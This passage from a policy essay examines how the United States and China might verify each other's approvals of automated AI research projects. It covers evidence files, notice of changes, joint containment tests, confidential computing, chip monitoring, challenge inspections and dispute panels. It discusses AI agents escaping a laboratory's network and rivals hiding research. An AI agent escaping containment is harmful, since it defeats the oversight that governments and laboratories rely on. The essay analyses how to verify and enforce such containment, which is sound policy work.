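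The evidence file would also be very useful to anyone attacking the laboratory, since it shows the network's layout and the weaknesses testers found. Beijing might let Americans read it in China without taking copies. Or the regulator could send Washington a cryptographic commitment to the whole file on the day of approval and reveal individual pages only if a dispute arose. Officials could not then rewrite the file after an accident, though they could have lied in it from the start. Neither government gives the other files like this today.

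By the ninth week a new model may be directing the research, and the file would then describe a system that no longer exists. Washington would therefore want notice of changes before they happen, with enough time to object. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that new capabilities can arise unexpectedly, which makes it hard to schedule audits at the right intervals. It would be better to tie notice to events, such as a new model taking over, a new connection to another network or a large increase in computing power.

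Such notices would reveal how fast the laboratory was progressing, which rivals want to know. Governments have accepted a similar drawback for missiles. A 1988 agreement still requires Washington and Moscow to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours in advance, and China made a similar agreement with Russia in 2009. The new US-China incident channel is the nearest equivalent for AI. So far the governments have described it as a way to report incidents, so Washington would not learn through it about a change that had gone smoothly.

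### Letting the rival test and watch

A file can be complete and accurate even if the test it describes was too easy. American testers could check for this by repeating some of the work with their own questions and methods of escape. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites with their own instruments. The two governments then agreed on new verification terms for a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, and the treaty entered into force in 1990. A joint test of one AI condition could serve the same purpose without committing either side to anything larger.

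The main secrets at risk are the model's weights and the way the laboratory uses its agents. The testers have secrets too, since a set of hacking problems written by the National Security Agency could show Beijing which software flaws the agency knows about. Confidential computing might protect both sides. In this technique, a chip runs a program in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read, then issues a signed statement of which program it ran. One side could supply the weights and the other the questions, and only the score would come out.

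OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, has piloted such an approach with UK AISI and Anthropic, and according to Lawfare, others could use it at scale today. The pilot is encouraging for a single test of a single model, but it involved neither an institute trying to steal the model nor a developer trying to fool the institute with a state's help. Washington and Beijing would also have to agree on whose chip to trust. A score would help mainly with assessing capabilities. To check containment, testers need to attack the laboratory's actual network.

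The United States and China have no joint test of this kind, and even American companies find one difficult to arrange. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed this year to stress-test each other's public models. Those models were already on sale and both companies are subject to the same courts, so an agreement to test secret research systems in rival countries would be far harder to reach.

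Tests do not show how people in the laboratory behave on an ordinary day. Foreign observers could see whether the duty officer was at the desk, whether staff bypassed the rules when in a hurry, and whether managers stopped work when an alarm sounded. They would help most with the third condition, human control, which documents describe poorly. But they would also overhear ideas, learn which researchers mattered most and perhaps try to recruit them. No rival government has observers in an AI laboratory.

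China admits some foreign inspectors. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that true regulatory independence is unrealistic there but that competence, transparency and oversight are plausible goals. Its example is civil nuclear power, where the IAEA inspects facilities alongside two Chinese bodies inside ministries led by the Communist Party. China chose which facilities to offer for those inspections, so the precedent better supports admitting observers to an approved project than searching for a hidden one. Beijing might find observers from a neutral country easier to accept than Americans, but it would worry that those observers would tell Washington what they saw.

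### Looking beyond the approved project

The second condition limits the project to 50,000 chips. To check that limit, Washington would want to monitor the project's computing through chip counts, power meters and devices on network cables. This would address the suspicion that the laboratory was doing more work than it had declared, but it would also reveal where valuable data centres are and when large experiments run. Parts of such a system exist, but no two governments use one to check each other.

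American export controls make this check especially awkward. Washington could use a full list of the chips in a Chinese data centre to identify those supplied by smugglers, and a list of computing rented abroad to decide which suppliers to cut off. Beijing would therefore probably demand a promise that Washington would not use the declarations to enforce export rules, and members of Congress would probably object. The monitoring would also need the consent of other countries, because Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips in data centres overseas.

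Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a broader agreement, centered on computing, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the two sides do not trust each other. The agreement would halt the advance of dangerous capabilities, so it would leave national regulators little to approve.

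Washington would want challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a place of its choice, to look for a second laboratory that Beijing had not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which both countries have joined, already lets any member request one. The treaty organisation's executive council can block a request only with a three-quarters majority. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at its border and may take up to 108 hours after the arrival to admit the inspectors to the site. It can also cover up sensitive equipment unrelated to the request.

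No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States also weakened its own commitment with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and bars samples taken on American soil from going to laboratories abroad. If the United States reserved the right to refuse inspections of chemical plants, it would surely want the same right for data centres. A five-day delay before inspectors gain access would also give an AI laboratory enough time to delete its records and move its agents elsewhere.

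The number of inspections allowed each year also matters. If intelligence had narrowed the search to 20 suspicious buildings, one of which held the hidden laboratory, three inspections a year would give Washington a 15 percent chance of inspecting the right one that year, and seven would raise the chance to 35 percent. A government would also have to expect its rival to use some visits to look around military sites.

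### What each side would be afraid to show

Washington worries more than Beijing that access would expose its companies' methods, because the strongest models are American. RAND sees some truth in the argument that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of the same secrets anyway, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. Self-improvement would cause such a speed-up. If automation doubled the pace of research, a two-month lead would represent as much progress as a four-month lead did before.

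Beijing would worry more about revealing its chip supply and its weaknesses. It has reason to, because former American officials value the AI talks partly for the insight they give Washington into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). An American inspector looking for a safety fault might also notice which components the laboratory could not replace.

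Identical access would therefore require unequal sacrifices, so the two governments might do better to exchange different things. For example, China could let Americans count chips at approved sites, and the United States could let Chinese testers query American models through protected hardware. EconoTimes quotes a cautious version of this idea from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details. Amodo similarly suggests checking a narrow set of claims while developers withhold their weights, data and evaluation questions, and supporting the results with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

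In the example, Washington might accept the finding on containment on the basis of published criteria, the evidence file, notice of changes and one round of American tests, since Beijing also wants the agents contained. That would not be enough for the finding on the chip limit, because the extra chips might be somewhere else. Washington would need monitoring and some way to visit undeclared sites. For the finding on the ten-minute halt, it would need repeated drills and preferably an observer. Washington could accept the first finding, reject the second and treat the third as provisional, which would be more useful to both governments than a single yes or no on all three.

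If an American laboratory ran the same project, China would have no American approval to examine, because CAISI cannot approve or block projects. Beijing's first demand would probably be a law giving some American authority the power to stop the work. It would also ask what would happen if a later president had the law repealed or told the agency not to enforce it. American officials would ask about the Communist Party's power over the Chinese regulator, and both sets of questions would be fair.

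### What allies would need

Britain or Japan would have less reason to suspect that Washington was deliberately hiding a violation. Their main doubts would be about competence and about how much risk the Americans were willing to accept. They already test models together, and their intelligence services share information. A rough comparison of what each relationship would need looks like this:

| Check | Between allies | Between the United States and China |
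|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | For every condition | For every condition |
| Evidence file | A summary, with the full file on request | The full file, read where its owner keeps it |
| Notice of changes | For major changes | For major changes, before they happen |
| Repeated tests | On an occasional sample | On every advanced project |
| Foreign observers | Exchanges of staff | Regular presence, perhaps from a neutral country |
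| Monitoring of computing | Seldom | Wherever the agreement limits computing |
| Challenge inspection | Seldom | For suspected hidden sites |

Certifying whole countries would also suit allies better than rivals because, as Baker and colleagues observe, such a scheme for civilian AI is not designed to withstand a major state effort to evade it.

Allies should be careful with the most advanced projects, because an escaped agent could harm Britain as easily as China. Britain depends on American companies for access to their models, so its government might find it hard to disagree openly with an American approval. Allied approval would therefore do little to persuade Beijing, even if the allied testers had done their work well.

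### When the reviewers disagree

Suppose American testers escape from the Chinese laboratory's network in the tenth week, and the Chinese regulator replies that they used a password no agent could have obtained. Both sides agree on what happened but not on whether the project has failed the condition. Other disputes, such as whether an agent had escaped at all, would be simpler to settle because the testers could repeat the test with both teams watching.

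Rival powers have usually handled such questions between themselves. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission to discuss complaints under their arms control treaties, but it could not decide anything unless both agreed. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defence did not allow it. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft. Construction continued until 1987, and the Soviet foreign minister did not admit the violation until 1989. An automated research project approved for six months would end long before a dispute like that was resolved.

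*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a joint group with technical officials and industry and cybersecurity representatives, and provides for consultation and review after an incident. This would improve the discussion, and technical staff who already knew each other would probably sort out many misunderstandings. But the proposal is modeled on existing military consultations between the two countries, and consultation does not produce a ruling when the two sides understand each other and still disagree.

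An international body could make the ruling but would have trouble enforcing it. The IAEA can refer a state to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against itself. A panel of three experts, one from each country and one chosen by both, would at least produce a majority. Its neutral member would decide most cases, so the governments would have to choose that person before any dispute. The panel should rule only on whether the project met the condition. If it also ruled on acceptable risk, neither government would be likely to obey it.

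The agreement also has to specify whether work on a project continues while the panel deliberates. If it does, a four-month dispute would outlast two-thirds of a six-month project. But if every objection stops the work, each government can slow its rival by objecting. Suppose an objection brings an automatic 20-day pause and each government may make three a year. Either government could then stop a sound project for 60 days, or about 16 percent of the year. RAND's point about leads of a few months suggests that both would be tempted to do so.

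A partial freeze would be a reasonable compromise. The laboratory could keep using the model and the number of chips that the rival had last accepted, but it could not add chips, connect new networks or hand the research to a new model until the panel ruled. It would also have to preserve its logs and a copy of the system. A full stop would be automatic only after a failure that both teams had reproduced, such as an agent reaching the internet. The accepted model might still make the next discovery during the freeze. But inspectors could check most of the freeze's terms with the monitoring described above, so the objecting government would soon know if the laboratory had broken them.
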